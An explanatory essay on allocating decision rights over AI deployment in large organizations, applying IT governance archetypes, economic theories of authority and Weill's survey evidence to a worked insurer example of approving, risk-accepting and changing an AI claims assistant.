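# Who should hold decision rights over AI deployment inside large organizations

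## What is a decision right, and which decisions about AI need an owner?

A decision right is the recognized authority to make a given kind of decision. In a small firm the owner holds nearly all of them, but a large organization has to spread rights over technology, hiring and spending among executives, business units, specialists and committees. Decision rights are centralized when people at the level of the whole organization decide, and decentralized when business units, line managers (who run day-to-day business) or teams do.

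When a bank, a ministry or an AI company wants to deploy an AI system, somebody needs the authority to approve or reject it. Researchers have studied who should hold this kind of authority over computers since the 1960s, in a field now called information technology (IT) governance, and over that time organizations have alternated between central and local control. Peterson, O'Callaghan and Ribbers (2000), in *Information technology governance by design*, describe a preoccupation with centralization in the 1970s, a drift toward local control in the 1980s and a return to the center in the 1990s. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2020), in *Centralization and Decentralization Decisions*, attribute much of this change to technology. Mainframes needed a central department to run them, personal computers and the web let units buy and run their own systems, and virtualization and cloud computing then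 led organizations to centralize authority again.

### Deciding, being heard and answering for it

*Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004) gives the most useful definitions for AI. Management means making particular decisions, while governance sets out in advance who makes each type of decision, who has a say in it and how those people are held accountable. Weill compares this to finance, where a chief financial officer doesn't sign every check but sets the rules for who may spend what and how they account for it.

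Decision rights, input rights and accountability are three separate things to assign. The holder of a decision right makes the decision. The holder of an input right can speak before the decision but cannot make or block it. Accountability is the obligation to answer for how one used either right, and Weill applies it to advisers as well as decision-makers. Input and decision rights are easy to confuse in practice. If a legal department can stop a project, it holds a share of the decision right, even if the organization chart lists it as an adviser.

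Accountability can also become separated from the decision. Peterson (2004), in *Crafting Information Technology Governance*, criticizes business executives who assume that the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT, is handling governance, and who then blame IT when the results disappoint. Peterson also adds the procedures for making and monitoring decisions to Weill's definition. This seems right, because a decision right is not worth much if nobody knows how to exercise it or who holds it. *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that only about one in three senior managers knows how their company governs its IT.

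Decision rights don't depend on where the equipment sits. *Framing the Frameworks* (Brown and Grant, 2005), a review of IT governance research, quotes an earlier definition that is based only on where responsibility and control lie, not on where IT resources are located. For example, an AI model can run in a central data center while a branch manager decides what to use it for.

A newer use of "decision rights" could cause confusion. A 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, the research center at MIT where Weill did this work, applies the phrase to how work is divided between people and AI systems, depending on how ambiguous and risky a task is. Its example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. This newer sense covers whether an agent may refund a customer without asking anyone, while IT governance has always been about who in the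 company may give the agent that freedom. Another 2026 MIT CISR briefing, on governing generative AI, keeps the older sense and lists clear decision rights alongside principles, policies, processes and platforms.

### Six ways to hold a decision

Weill sorts the possible holders into six "archetypes" with political names. A company can use different archetypes for different decisions. Weill applies them to five kinds of IT decision: general principles for using IT, technical architecture, shared infrastructure, the applications the business needs, and investment. Input rights can follow the same six archetypes, but often follow a different one from the decision right for the same decision.

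In a business monarchy, senior business executives decide for everyone. State Street, a financial services company, had a committee of this kind, on which the CIO sat as an equal with the chief operating officer, the chief administrative officer and senior executives from the business units. In an IT monarchy, IT executives decide. At UPS, the delivery company, a committee of senior IT managers decided the architecture. Brown and Grant class both monarchies as centralized. This is fair even when members of an IT monarchy come from the business units, because they still make one rule for the whole company. At DuPont, for example, the team that enforced the architecture included the CIOs of the largest business units.

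In the feudal archetype, each business unit leader or owner of a key business process decides for their own domain, which Brown and Grant equate with decentralization. Anarchy is more decentralized still, because individuals or very small groups decide for themselves. An employee who pastes customers' letters into a chatbot on a private account is practicing anarchy in Weill's sense, whatever the official policy is. Weill found a few companies that openly allowed anarchy where customers needed very fast responses.

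The other two archetypes fall between centralized and decentralized. In the federal one, the center and the units decide together. In a duopoly, IT executives decide with one business group, and how centralized the arrangement is depends on which group that is. A duopoly of corporate IT and the top executives is close to fully centralized. Corporate IT can also form a separate duopoly with each business unit, which gives each unit a real say in its own decisions.

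Unlike a range from central to local, the archetypes show who holds authority at the center. A business monarchy and an IT monarchy are equally centralized, but general managers and engineers would probably look for different things in the same AI system. An instruction to centralize AI decisions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who at the center should make them.

### The two meanings of "federal"

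"Federal" needs more care than the other names, because two lines of research use it for different arrangements.

Weill calls a decision federal when top executives and at least one other business group, such as the unit leaders, make it together. IT executives may join them but can't stand in for either group. The analogy is to a country and its states working together, with all the compromise that involves.

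Sambamurthy and Zmud (1999), in *Arrangements for information technology governance*, use the word for a split. They distinguish three activities:

- infrastructure, which covers hardware and software platforms, networks, data architecture and the standards for buying equipment
- IT use, which covers the choice and planning of applications, budgets and day-to-day service
- project management, which covers the work of conceiving, acquiring, developing and introducing systems

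Corporate IT, divisional IT or line management may have authority over each activity. In the typical federal arrangement, corporate IT decides on infrastructure and the divisions decide on IT use, and neither needs the other's agreement.

Denford and colleagues reduce the original eight company cases to a logical rule that an organization is federal if the center holds infrastructure but not IT use, regardless of who holds project management. The rule fits all four federal companies, but it is slightly too narrow as a definition. Schwarz and Taylor's *The Governance and Structure of the IT Organization* reproduces Sambamurthy and Zmud's wider list of nine feasible patterns. In one of the three federal patterns, corporate IT holds both infrastructure and IT use, but not project management. Peterson and colleagues allow the same combination in their table of eight hybrid forms. In all these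 federal and hybrid patterns, each decision has one holder, and the holders are not all in the same place.

Weill's arrangement can be called joint authority, and Sambamurthy and Zmud's can be called divided authority. Actual federations contain both. In the United States, authority is divided when the national government coins money and the states run their own school systems, but it is joint for amending the Constitution, which requires both levels to act.

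The two definitions differ enough that a company can be federal under one and not the other. Suppose IT executives decide on infrastructure and unit leaders decide on applications. Weill would classify the first decision as an IT monarchy and the second as feudal, and neither as federal. Sambamurthy and Zmud would consider this close to a model federal company.

Joint and divided arrangements are often conflated in the literature. Peterson's 2004 article cites Weill, as well as Sambamurthy and Zmud, for the popularity of "the federal model", then defines it as central control of infrastructure with local control of applications, which is a divided arrangement. Brown and Grant treat Weill's federal archetype as a continuation of the older middle ground between center and units, and note that it has the same name. One of Weill's own illustrations also reads more like a divided arrangement than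 a joint one. A pharmaceutical company bought a single business software system for the whole enterprise, set a few common data definitions, and helped each region configure the rest as it liked.

Weill's survey results on federal decision making concern joint decisions, while Sambamurthy and Zmud's cases concern divided ones. A finding about one is weak evidence about the other, because the two work so differently. A joint decision can stall when the parties disagree, so it needs a way to resolve the disagreement. At UPS, a business manager and an architect had to agree on exceptions to the company's technical standards. Each wrote a one-page case, and if they still disagreed, the question went to the architecture committee, then to the CIO, and finally to the executive committee. A divided arrangement avoids this kind of deadlock, but people can quarrel over whose decision it was.

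### Three decisions about an AI system

Weill's five IT decisions were meant for networks and business software, and none of them quite matches what an organization has to decide about an AI system. Practitioners have started to write longer lists. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, for example, separates the power to approve the use of AI from the power to accept its risk, and adds others, such as overriding a control or retiring a system. Three decisions take a system from proposal into service and through its working life.

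Use approval is the decision to let people in the organization use an AI system for a stated purpose. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead despite the risk that remains after safeguards. Model change approval is the decision to alter a model already in service. This includes changes to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, the tools it can use or the supplier's version.

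Suppose an insurer has motor, household and travel divisions, and the head of household claims wants an assistant that uses an outside supplier's language model. It would read the claim form, the photographs and the policy, summarize the file, and draft a recommendation to pay, refuse or investigate. A human adjuster would still decide every claim. In 2004 this might have been treated as a purely local matter. Peterson reproduces a chart that puts a web interface for insurance claims among the local applications, at the business end of the scale of authority.

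The head of household claims proposes the use and must state its purpose, which is to draft recommendations on household claims under €10,000 for an adjuster to review. The legal department, the data protection officer and the adjusters have input rights. The chief operating officer decides, and answers to the chief executive if it turns out the company should never have used such a system for this purpose. The approval covers only this purpose, so the travel division must make its own request if it wants to use the same assistant.

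Before launch, testers run the assistant on 2,000 closed claims. It gets 60 of them wrong, mostly by overlooking a clause that entitles the customer to more money. Adjusters who review the drafts catch 48 of the errors, so 12 customers in 2,000 would still receive too little. A second reviewer might catch most of those but would cost more money. Someone has to decide whether 12 is acceptable. The head of household claims proposes to go ahead, and the actuaries, compliance staff and complaints team give their views. The head of the household division then decides. The division head answers to the executive committee for the underpaid claims and any penalty that follows.

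The chief operating officer's earlier approval did not cover this, because nobody knew the error rate then. It covered only the system's purpose, and the insurer might approve a purpose and later find the errors far too frequent. The insurer should also refuse some purposes even when the system makes hardly any errors. For example, an assistant that accurately predicted which customers would settle for a low offer could pass every test and still fail use approval.

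Eight months after launch, the supplier releases a new version of the model. The engineer who maintains the assistant proposes the switch and reruns the 2,000 claims. Adjusters and testers comment. The division's claims technology manager decides, and answers to the head of the division for any faults the new version introduces. The same manager decides whether the team can reword the assistant's instructions so that it flags suspected fraud more readily. Neither change involves the insurer training a model, but either may alter how the assistant treats customers, so the definition covers more than changes to the model's weights.

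Some changes reopen earlier decisions. If the new version would leave 30 customers underpaid instead of 12, the technology manager can't approve it alone, because the head of the division accepted only 12. If the engineer proposes to connect the assistant to the payment system so that it can settle small claims by itself, the chief operating officer has to decide again, because the assistant was approved only for drafting and would now be paying claims, even though the change is formally one of tools.

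The insurer's arrangement is divided, with use approval at the center and the other two decisions in the household division. The use approval would be joint if the chief operating officer and the head of the division both had to sign it, and a duopoly if the CIO and the head of the division did. Many companies would instead want a chief risk officer to accept the risk. The arrangement can fail without anyone breaking a rule. If the supplier changes the model version without notice, the technology manager still has the official right to approve changes (formal authority) but no effective control over what happens (real authority).

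## Why would it matter who decides?

If everyone in an organization knew the same things and wanted the same outcome, it would hardly matter who held a decision right. At the insurer, the chief operating officer and the head of household claims would reach the same decision about the assistant. Most economic theories of authority therefore start from differences in what people know and want. Another theory starts from the mistakes that even well-meaning reviewers make. All of this work predates today's AI systems, so any conclusions we draw from it about AI are inferences.

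### Moving the decision to the knowledge

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) sorts knowledge by how hard it is to pass on. Prices and quantities are general knowledge because they are easy to add up and send to head office. A machine operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine is specific knowledge because it is hard to pass on. Knowledge has been passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so someone who buys a physics textbook has not yet acquired the physics in it.

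Specific knowledge can look easy to transfer in hindsight. Suppose an adjuster knows that one builder's reports always describe old water damage as recent. The adjuster could have told the chief operating officer this in a sentence, but nobody knew beforehand that this fact would matter and a thousand others wouldn't. Jensen and Meckling argue that the relevant measure is the effort of passing on all these facts.

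An organization can give a decision right to whoever has the relevant knowledge, or send the knowledge to whoever holds the right. In a market, people with the knowledge acquire the rights without anyone planning it, because the person who can make the best use of an asset will usually pay the most for it. Employees can't sell their decision rights, so top managers have to assign them. Managers also have to measure and reward performance so that people use their rights in the company's interest.

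When the right to make a decision moves down the hierarchy, poor information usually causes fewer bad decisions and conflicting objectives cause more. A division head knows more about household claims than the chief executive does, but may care more about the division's targets than about the company. Jensen and Meckling add the costs of both problems and place the right where the total is lowest. Even there, the organization still makes some bad decisions because of poor information and some because of conflicting objectives.

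The best-informed person is sometimes near the top. A chief financial officer probably knows most about how the company should finance itself. Regulation also tends to shift authority upward, because the headquarters staff who deal with the regulator build up specific knowledge.

Better information technology can lead a company to centralize decisions or to delegate them. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used it to collect detailed sales information from its shops and send them hour-by-hour instructions. The department store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to local managers, who then chose their own stock. Jensen and Meckling assume the shape of their two cost curves and measure neither, so the insurer can use their theory to decide what to compare, but not to determine which level is best.

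### Separating proposals from approvals

So far the whole decision sits in one place. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide it into four steps:

- initiation, which is making the proposal
- ratification, which is choosing the proposals to go ahead
- implementation, which is carrying them out
- monitoring, which is measuring how people performed and rewarding them accordingly

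"Separation of Ownership and Control", by Fama and Jensen, groups initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. Its main claim is that when the people who manage a decision don't bear a major share of its financial consequences, someone else should control it. A manager who would earn a promotion from a successful launch, and lose little from a failed one, has a reason to propose too many launches. Requiring someone else's approval makes this harder. Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that the person who sends out bills should not also record payments.

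Having different people propose and approve decisions takes time, and the people who approve may know less than those who propose. Fama and Jensen therefore expect small firms to combine these roles when a few people have the relevant knowledge and also own the business. In large law and accounting partnerships, the team on a case similarly makes most of the decisions itself, and the partners have good reason to watch one another because they share the profits and the liability.

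A large organization can also separate proposal from approval while keeping both local. The knowledge needed to judge a proposal may itself be local, and Fama and Jensen expect large organizations to delegate approval as well as proposals. In the insurer's household division, the head of claims could propose and the head of the division could approve. This would be a weak safeguard if both received a bonus for the same cost savings.

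Fama and Jensen base their argument on a pattern across corporations, large partnerships, customer-owned financial firms and nonprofits. Where the top managers don't bear most of the consequences of their decisions, some kind of board can approve major decisions and dismiss those managers. The argument also assumes that competition weeds out inefficient arrangements, so it is less persuasive for government agencies, which Fama and Jensen leave out of their analysis.

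### Holding a right without controlling the decision

A board can hold the right to approve proposals and still approve every one it receives. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains why this can be rational. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose a project, and neither initially knows what any project is worth. Both can investigate, and the superior learns the projects' worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

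An informed superior picks the project they prefer. An uninformed superior approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate controls the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, if the superior properly investigates one proposal in five and the subordinate is well informed nine times in ten, the subordinate controls 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions, even though the superior holds the formal right to all of them.

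The superior's expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is the value of the superior's favorite project, α is the fraction of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and g(E) is the cost of investigating. Investigating more gives the superior more control, but the subordinate then has less reason to study a proposal that the superior will probably overrule. If the superior hands over formal authority, the subordinate takes more initiative, but the superior loses control over the choice. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to the superior and a lot to the subordinate, especially when the superior trusts the subordinate's choices or lacks experience.

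Several conditions can give subordinates more real authority without changing the organization chart. A superior with many subordinates has less time to check each proposal. Checking also delays the benefit of a good proposal, and in the model a short enough deadline can make it rational to approve without checking. Having several superiors doesn't necessarily lead to more checking, because if they share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the work to the others. Several checkers can still do better than one when thorough checking is very demanding for any one person.

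The superior also depends on what the subordinate chooses to reveal. When their interests differ widely, a subordinate who fears being overruled may withhold information that would help the superior investigate. Central authority can therefore reduce how much information reaches the center.

Rubber-stamping makes sense in the basic model because the subordinate's favorite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. This is a poor assumption for an AI system that could do serious harm. Aghion and Tirole consider a variation in which one project would cause a loss and the subordinate can prove which one it is. An uninformed superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that project out. By the same logic, an executive who doesn't understand language models can exercise real authority by insisting on test results, as long as someone can verify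 them.

### When coordination is a reason to centralize

People often argue for a central AI office on the grounds that divisions need to coordinate, for example by using compatible data or treating customers alike. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, show that a need for coordination isn't enough. In their model, two divisions each make one decision, d₁ and d₂. Each faces local conditions, θ₁ and θ₂, that only its own manager can observe. Apart from a constant, the first division's profit is:

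−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Each division loses money when its decision fits local conditions badly or differs from the other division's. The number δ measures how important coordination is compared with local fit. Each manager gives a weight of λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, so λ is ½ for an impartial manager and 1 for one who cares only about their own division. Headquarters cares about both divisions' profits equally, but it knows only what the managers report and can't verify it.

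Under central control, each manager expects headquarters to impose a compromise, and so exaggerates how unusual local conditions are. The more coordination matters, the more headquarters will compromise, and the less informative managers' reports become. Under local control, a greater need for coordination improves communication, because each manager pays more attention to the other's plans and has less need to exaggerate. Managers still tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the gap narrows as coordination becomes more important.

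Central control does better than local control only when coordination is important enough and managers are biased enough toward their own divisions. If λ, the weight managers put on their own division's profit, is below 17/28 (about 0.61), local control does better however large δ, the importance of coordination, is. Managers who value a euro of the other division's profit at more than about 65 cents of their own should therefore keep their decision rights.

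Alonso and colleagues use General Motors as an illustration. Before 1918 its division managers received a share of their own division's profit, so they could gain by acting against the company's interests. The company later tied bonuses to both divisional and company profit, and set up committees where divisions exchanged information without giving up authority. The case is consistent with the theory but isn't a test of it, and the paper cites no statistical study that tests it.

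The result also depends on symmetry between the divisions. If one division decides first, it can choose what suits it and leave the other to adjust. Centralization then does better whenever coordination is important enough, even if the managers are only slightly biased. This seems relevant to AI, since one division often adopts a system early and the rest have to accept its supplier and data formats.

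In the model of Alonso and colleagues, local authority can be better even though sending a message takes no effort, because managers have reasons to distort what they send. Jensen and Meckling's case for local authority depends instead on the difficulty of passing knowledge on, so easier communication might seem to weaken it.

### One approval or two

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argue that how many good projects an organization rejects, and how many bad ones it accepts, depends on how it combines its reviewers' judgments. In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval at each successive level, while in a polyarchy it can go ahead if any one reviewer accepts it.

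Suppose an organization receives 90 sound proposals for AI systems and 10 harmful ones. A single reviewer who passes 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the harmful ones approves 81 sound proposals and 2 harmful ones.

Suppose a second, equally accurate reviewer judges each proposal independently. If both must approve, 81% of sound proposals pass (0.9 × 0.9), as do 4% of harmful ones (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both reviewers reject it, which happens to 1% of sound proposals and 64% of harmful ones. In the table, approving a sound proposal scores 1 and approving a harmful one scores −c.

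| Rule | Sound proposals approved | Harmful proposals approved | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer is enough | 89.1 | 3.6 | 89.1 − 3.6c |
| One reviewer | 81 | 2 | 81 − 2c |
| Both must approve | 72.9 | 0.4 | 72.9 − 0.4c |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both approvals loses 8.1 sound proposals and stops 1.6 more harmful ones. If a harmful approval does c times as much harm as a sound one does good, this is worth doing when 1.6c is greater than 8.1, which means c is above about 5.1. Letting either reviewer approve has the same break-even point, because it gains 8.1 sound proposals and lets through 1.6 more harmful ones. Requiring both approvals is therefore the best of the three rules when c is above about 5.1, and letting either reviewer approve is best when c is lower.

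The best approval rule depends on how much harm a bad approval does. If a harmful approval does only as much harm as a sound one does good, the net value is 85.5 when either reviewer can approve, 79 when one reviewer decides and 72.5 when both must approve. If it does 20 times as much harm, the values are 17.1, 41 and 64.9.

The break-even point also depends on how common harmful proposals are. If only 1 proposal in 100 were harmful, and the reviewers were equally accurate, the break-even point would rise to about 56. If an organization requires two signatures for everything, most of the proposals it rejects will be sound, so the rule is worthwhile only if the rare harmful proposal is very expensive.

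These figures exclude the cost of reviewing. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the cost of each evaluation against the errors it prevents. The second reviewer has to look at the 83 proposals the first passed if both must approve, but only the 17 the first rejected if either can approve. If each review costs a twentieth of the gain from a sound approval, a single reviewer becomes the best choice when c is between about 4.5 and 7.7.

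In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz observe that enough reviewers in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, even if each did only slightly better than chance. They name cost as the obstacle. In practice, another obstacle is that reviewers are rarely independent.

If the second reviewer copies the first, both rules give the same result as a single reviewer, with 81 sound approvals and 2 harmful ones, so the second review adds work but no benefit. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests such copying could be common, because a busy executive who sees that a trusted expert has already approved a system has little reason to investigate it again.

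A second reviewer can even make things worse. Suppose both reviewers rely on the same test report, and the 2 harmful proposals that the first reviewer approves do harm that the tests didn't cover. The second reviewer then approves them too. If the two still reject sound proposals independently of each other, requiring both approvals leaves 72.9 sound proposals and the same 2 harmful ones.

Reviewers may also be less careful because they know someone else is checking. If each lets through 45% of harmful proposals instead of 20%, the pair stops no more of them than one careful reviewer would. A second approval helps most when the second reviewer uses different evidence and hasn't seen the first verdict.

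### Predictions for the three AI decisions

Under these theories, who should approve an AI use depends on the use. If the travel division wants an assistant to summarize its own meeting notes, the other divisions are hardly affected, so Alonso and colleagues' model supports a local decision. If a proposed use would commit every division to one data format, the case for central approval is stronger, particularly if the division heads' pay depends only on their own results. Jensen and Meckling would also favor central approval where the main uncertainty is how a regulator will react. Fama and Jensen require only that whoever proposes a use doesn't also approve it, which is possible under either arrangement.

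Risk acceptance is harder, because the people who know most about the risk may also gain most from ignoring it. Claims staff understand what a missed clause means for a household, so Jensen and Meckling would place the decision close to them. Fama and Jensen would still keep it away from the head of household claims, who benefits from faster processing. The insurer can reconcile the two by having claims staff supply the evidence and someone else decide. That person needs enough time to study the evidence, since if an executive signs fifty risk acceptances a week, the claims department is in effect making the decisions. A second approval is justified where a mistake would cause very large losses. Fama and Jensen's theory is about protecting owners, but the insurer must also count the losses of underpaid customers.

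The theories mostly support letting the team that runs the system approve model changes. The team's knowledge is specific and goes out of date quickly, and a distant approver working to a deadline would probably approve changes without examining them. If most changes are harmless and the team can undo a bad one within minutes, a mistake is unlikely to do enough damage to justify a second approval. The case for local approval is weaker when several divisions share one model, because a new instruction that helps with household claims could make results worse for travel claims.

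Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. The superior steps in only when the loss is larger than the cost of stopping. This would suit a change to the wording of the assistant's drafts but not a connection to the payment system, because the insurer can't easily recover money that the assistant has paid to thousands of customers by mistake.

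## Do organizations perform better when technology decisions are centralized?

Economic theories of authority imply that the best place for a decision depends on who has the relevant knowledge, whose interests conflict and how much harm a mistake would do, so no single arrangement should work best everywhere. The evidence mostly fits this. In a large survey of enterprises, the most profitable companies centralized more of their technology decisions, while the fastest-growing ones centralized fewer. US states with more central control usually ranked higher for their use of technology. None of this research can show that the degree of centralization caused the results.

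### Who decided in 256 enterprises

In 2002 Weill surveyed 256 enterprises, each with several business units, in 23 countries. About 46% were in the Americas, 43% in Europe and 11% in Asia and the Pacific. Government bodies made up 27% of the sample. More than 95% of respondents were CIOs. Weill could also compare the answers with financial results for 117 companies listed on US stock exchanges.

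The survey covered five kinds of IT decision, and Weill sorted the holders of each decision right into the six archetypes. The table gives the percentage of enterprises that used each archetype.

| Who decided | Principles | Architecture | Infrastructure | Application needs | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior business executives (business monarchy) | 27 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| IT executives (IT monarchy) | 18 | 73 | 59 | 8 | 9 |
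| Each unit leader separately (feudal) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Center and units jointly (federal) | 14 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| IT executives with one business group (duopoly) | 36 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| Individuals (anarchy) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No data | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Enterprises mostly left technical decisions to IT executives, who decided the architecture in 73% of enterprises and the infrastructure in 59%, but controlled investment in only 9%. Weill suspects that business managers felt unqualified to decide on architecture, weren't interested, or trusted IT staff to turn business principles into technical rules. Unit leaders rarely decided on their own except about application needs, which they did in 18% of enterprises.

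On business questions, enterprises differed much more in who made the decision than in who gave input. Both the center and the units had a say on investment in 93% of enterprises, although they decided it together in only 27%. Both levels also had input on principles in 83% of enterprises and on application needs in 81%.

### Scoring an arrangement

Weill measured success partly by asking the CIOs. Each CIO rated the importance of four outcomes from 1 to 5: cost-effective use of IT, getting more out of the company's assets, growth, and flexibility. The CIO then rated, also from 1 to 5, how successfully IT governance had influenced each outcome. The governance score combines the two sets of ratings:

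100 × Σ(importance × influence) / Σ(5 × importance)

Suppose a CIO rates the importance of the four outcomes as 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the influence of governance on them as 4, 3, 4 and 2. Multiplying each importance rating by its influence rating and adding the results gives 20 + 12 + 12 + 4 = 48. If every influence rating were 5, the total would be 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 70. The score is 100 × 48/70, or 68.6, close to the sample mean of 69.

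The score is an average influence rating, weighted by importance and multiplied by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20. The mean of 69 corresponds to an average rating of 3.45 out of 5, and the top third of enterprises scored above 74, or about 3.7 out of 5. If the CIO in the example had been slightly more generous and given governance a 5 instead of a 4 on the most important outcome, the enterprise's score would have risen from just below average to 75.7, which is in the top third.

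None of the four outcomes concerns errors, security or harm to customers. An insurer could score 100 while its systems underpaid claims, so the score is of little use for deciding who should accept a risk.

For the listed companies, Weill also used return on equity to measure profit, revenue growth to measure growth, and return on assets to measure how well a company used its assets. To compare companies across industries, Weill subtracted the industry's average from each company's three-year average, then divided the result by the industry's average. A company with a 12% return in an industry that averages 10% scores 20% above its industry. This method can give odd results when an industry's average is close to zero. For example, a company with a 3% return in an industry that averages 1% scores 200% above its industry.

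### Profit leaders, growth leaders and shared decisions

In the companies that led their industries on profit, senior business executives tended to set IT principles, architecture and investment budgets. Either they or IT executives decided on infrastructure. Centralizing these decisions suits a company that wants to control costs, because executives who set the technical standards can refuse expensive exceptions. The profit leaders still had the center and the business units decide together which applications they needed.

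Growth leaders left more decisions to their units. Unit leaders often controlled investment, which let them respond quickly to customers and try out new products. No archetype dominated for architecture or infrastructure, and many of these companies reported several architectures, in some cases perhaps one per unit. But senior executives typically set the principles. They also chose which business processes got IT support first, because the units wanted more than the IT staff could supply. On application needs, growth leaders were more centralized than profit leaders, so Weill's summary that growth leaders decentralize is a little too simple.

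Companies that led on return on assets differed again, using duopolies for all five decisions. Weill's explanation is that the IT group deals with every business unit, so it can spot chances to share systems between them.

The CIOs' scores combine several goals, so they give a different comparison. Enterprises with high scores typically used duopolies for decisions about principles and investment, but no archetype stood out among them for the other three decisions. Enterprises with low scores typically used joint federal decisions, which were associated with lower scores in every area except application needs.

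Joint decisions may go badly because they involve more people and more stages, and because the participants often disagree about what the decision is for. They may settle on a compromise that gives neither the center nor the units what they need. A duopoly also requires agreement, but only between two parties. A few enterprises, however, made federal decisions work by making the success of the whole enterprise an important goal for every manager. General Motors similarly tied its division managers' bonuses to both company and divisional profit.

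The result for application needs is probably the most relevant to AI, because deciding which applications the business needs is the closest of the five decisions to approving AI uses. Federal decisions weren't associated with low scores here, and Weill thinks they can work well if managers' rewards depend on results at both levels and the managers can tell shared needs from local ones. Organizations with low scores typically let each unit decide for itself. If the same holds for AI, a household division that approves its own AI uses alone will probably do worse than one that decides with the center. That is far from certain, because choosing an accounting package in 2002 was a fairly different problem from approving an AI use.

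Weill also looked for good combinations across the five decisions. In two of the three best common combinations, a duopoly set principles and IT executives controlled architecture and infrastructure. These two differed on investment and application needs. In the third, senior business executives decided everything except application needs. The evidence for these combinations is thin. Six archetypes and five decisions allow 7,776 combinations, and the ten most popular covered only a quarter of the sample, or about 64 enterprises, an average of around six per combination.

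### How much the survey can prove

The CIOs were rating arrangements that they had often helped design and usually took part in. A CIO may prefer sharing a decision with one business group to sitting on a large committee, where IT executives are optional members under Weill's definition of a federal decision. That preference could produce some of the gap between duopolies and federal arrangements even if both worked equally well. But a desire for power can't fully explain the ratings, because CIOs who only wanted power should have rated IT monarchies highest for principles and investment, and they didn't.

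Weill found that enterprises with higher governance scores also tended to have better financial results, including return on equity and growth in market value. Among firms following the same strategy, those with above-average scores were more than 20% more profitable than those with poor scores. These results make it less likely that the scores reflect only the CIO's impression. But a CIO may rate governance highly because the company is profitable. The 20% figure also compares firms with high and low scores, so it isn't an estimate of what a company would gain by centralizing.

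The governance score correlated most strongly with the share of senior managers who could accurately describe how their enterprise governed IT, not with where authority sat. CIOs estimated this share at 38% on average, with about 50% in the top half of enterprises and below 30% in the bottom half. Weill argues that people can't follow an arrangement they don't know about, which is hard to dispute. But the same CIO supplied both the governance score and the estimate of managers' knowledge, and a CIO who thinks governance works well will probably also think that colleagues understand it. Good results might also make managers pay attention to governance. Even so, telling people who decides takes little effort, so an organization doesn't need very strong evidence before trying it.

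Weill and Jeanne Ross, a colleague at MIT, reported in a 2005 MIT Sloan Management Review article that companies with effective governance changed some part of it about once a year, while those with less effective governance did so up to three times a year. Frequent changes could confuse people, or companies could be making them because their arrangements already work badly. According to the journal's summary, the article draws on the same survey of 256 enterprises, along with 40 case studies, so its agreement with the 2004 results is not independent confirmation. The article does not identify a single best formula for governing IT.

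A more basic problem is that some of the financial patterns may depend on a few companies. Unit leaders controlled investment in only 3% of all enterprises. If the share was the same among the 117 listed companies, the finding that growth leaders often decentralized investment is based on three or four of them. Business executives set the architecture in 6% of enterprises, which would be about seven listed companies on the same assumption.

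Weill examined each of six archetypes separately for each of five decisions. With three financial measures, that makes 90 possible correlations, of which four or five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Weill discloses that three of the correlations used fell just short of the accepted level, and kept them because they fitted the overall pattern and the case studies. Weill calls the patterns indicative and does not claim that an arrangement causes financial performance. The analysis left out many other things that affect a company's profits.

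Cause and effect could easily run the other way. A company that needs to cut costs may centralize to do so, and a company that is growing fast may not have had time to build a central office. Weill argues that successful companies choose arrangements to fit their goals. If so, a company that copies the profit leaders' arrangement without sharing their goals has no particular reason to expect their profits. The article still recommends the leaders' arrangements as starting points for companies that want similar results, but correlations can't support that recommendation. An earlier MIT working paper, also by Weill, starts from the premise that firms with above-average returns on IT must be making consistently better IT decisions, but weaker competition could also explain their returns.

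Weill's main example of good governance is State Street, a financial services company. Its IT was highly decentralized until January 2001, when a new chief executive took over who wanted customers to deal with one company rather than separate units. The executive committee then decided on IT principles and investment, IT executives controlled architecture and infrastructure, and the units and IT staff chose applications together. Consolidating the infrastructure saved a lot of money, and project managers said that architectural reviews helped them deliver faster by catching technical problems early. These are real benefits, but the evidence for them consists of early results and testimonials. State Street's revenue and net income grew by more than 15% a year between 1996 and 2002, but most of that period came before the change. The case is better evidence that a company can benefit from changing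 its governance when its strategy changes than that centralization works better.

The MIT research later grew to more than 1,000 firms in 60 countries, according to Weill's *How top performing enterprises govern IT*. The larger sample helps with the problem of small numbers, but the other problems remain if CIOs still grade their own arrangements and researchers still compare companies at one point in time.

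### Companies that succeeded, and companies with the same arrangement

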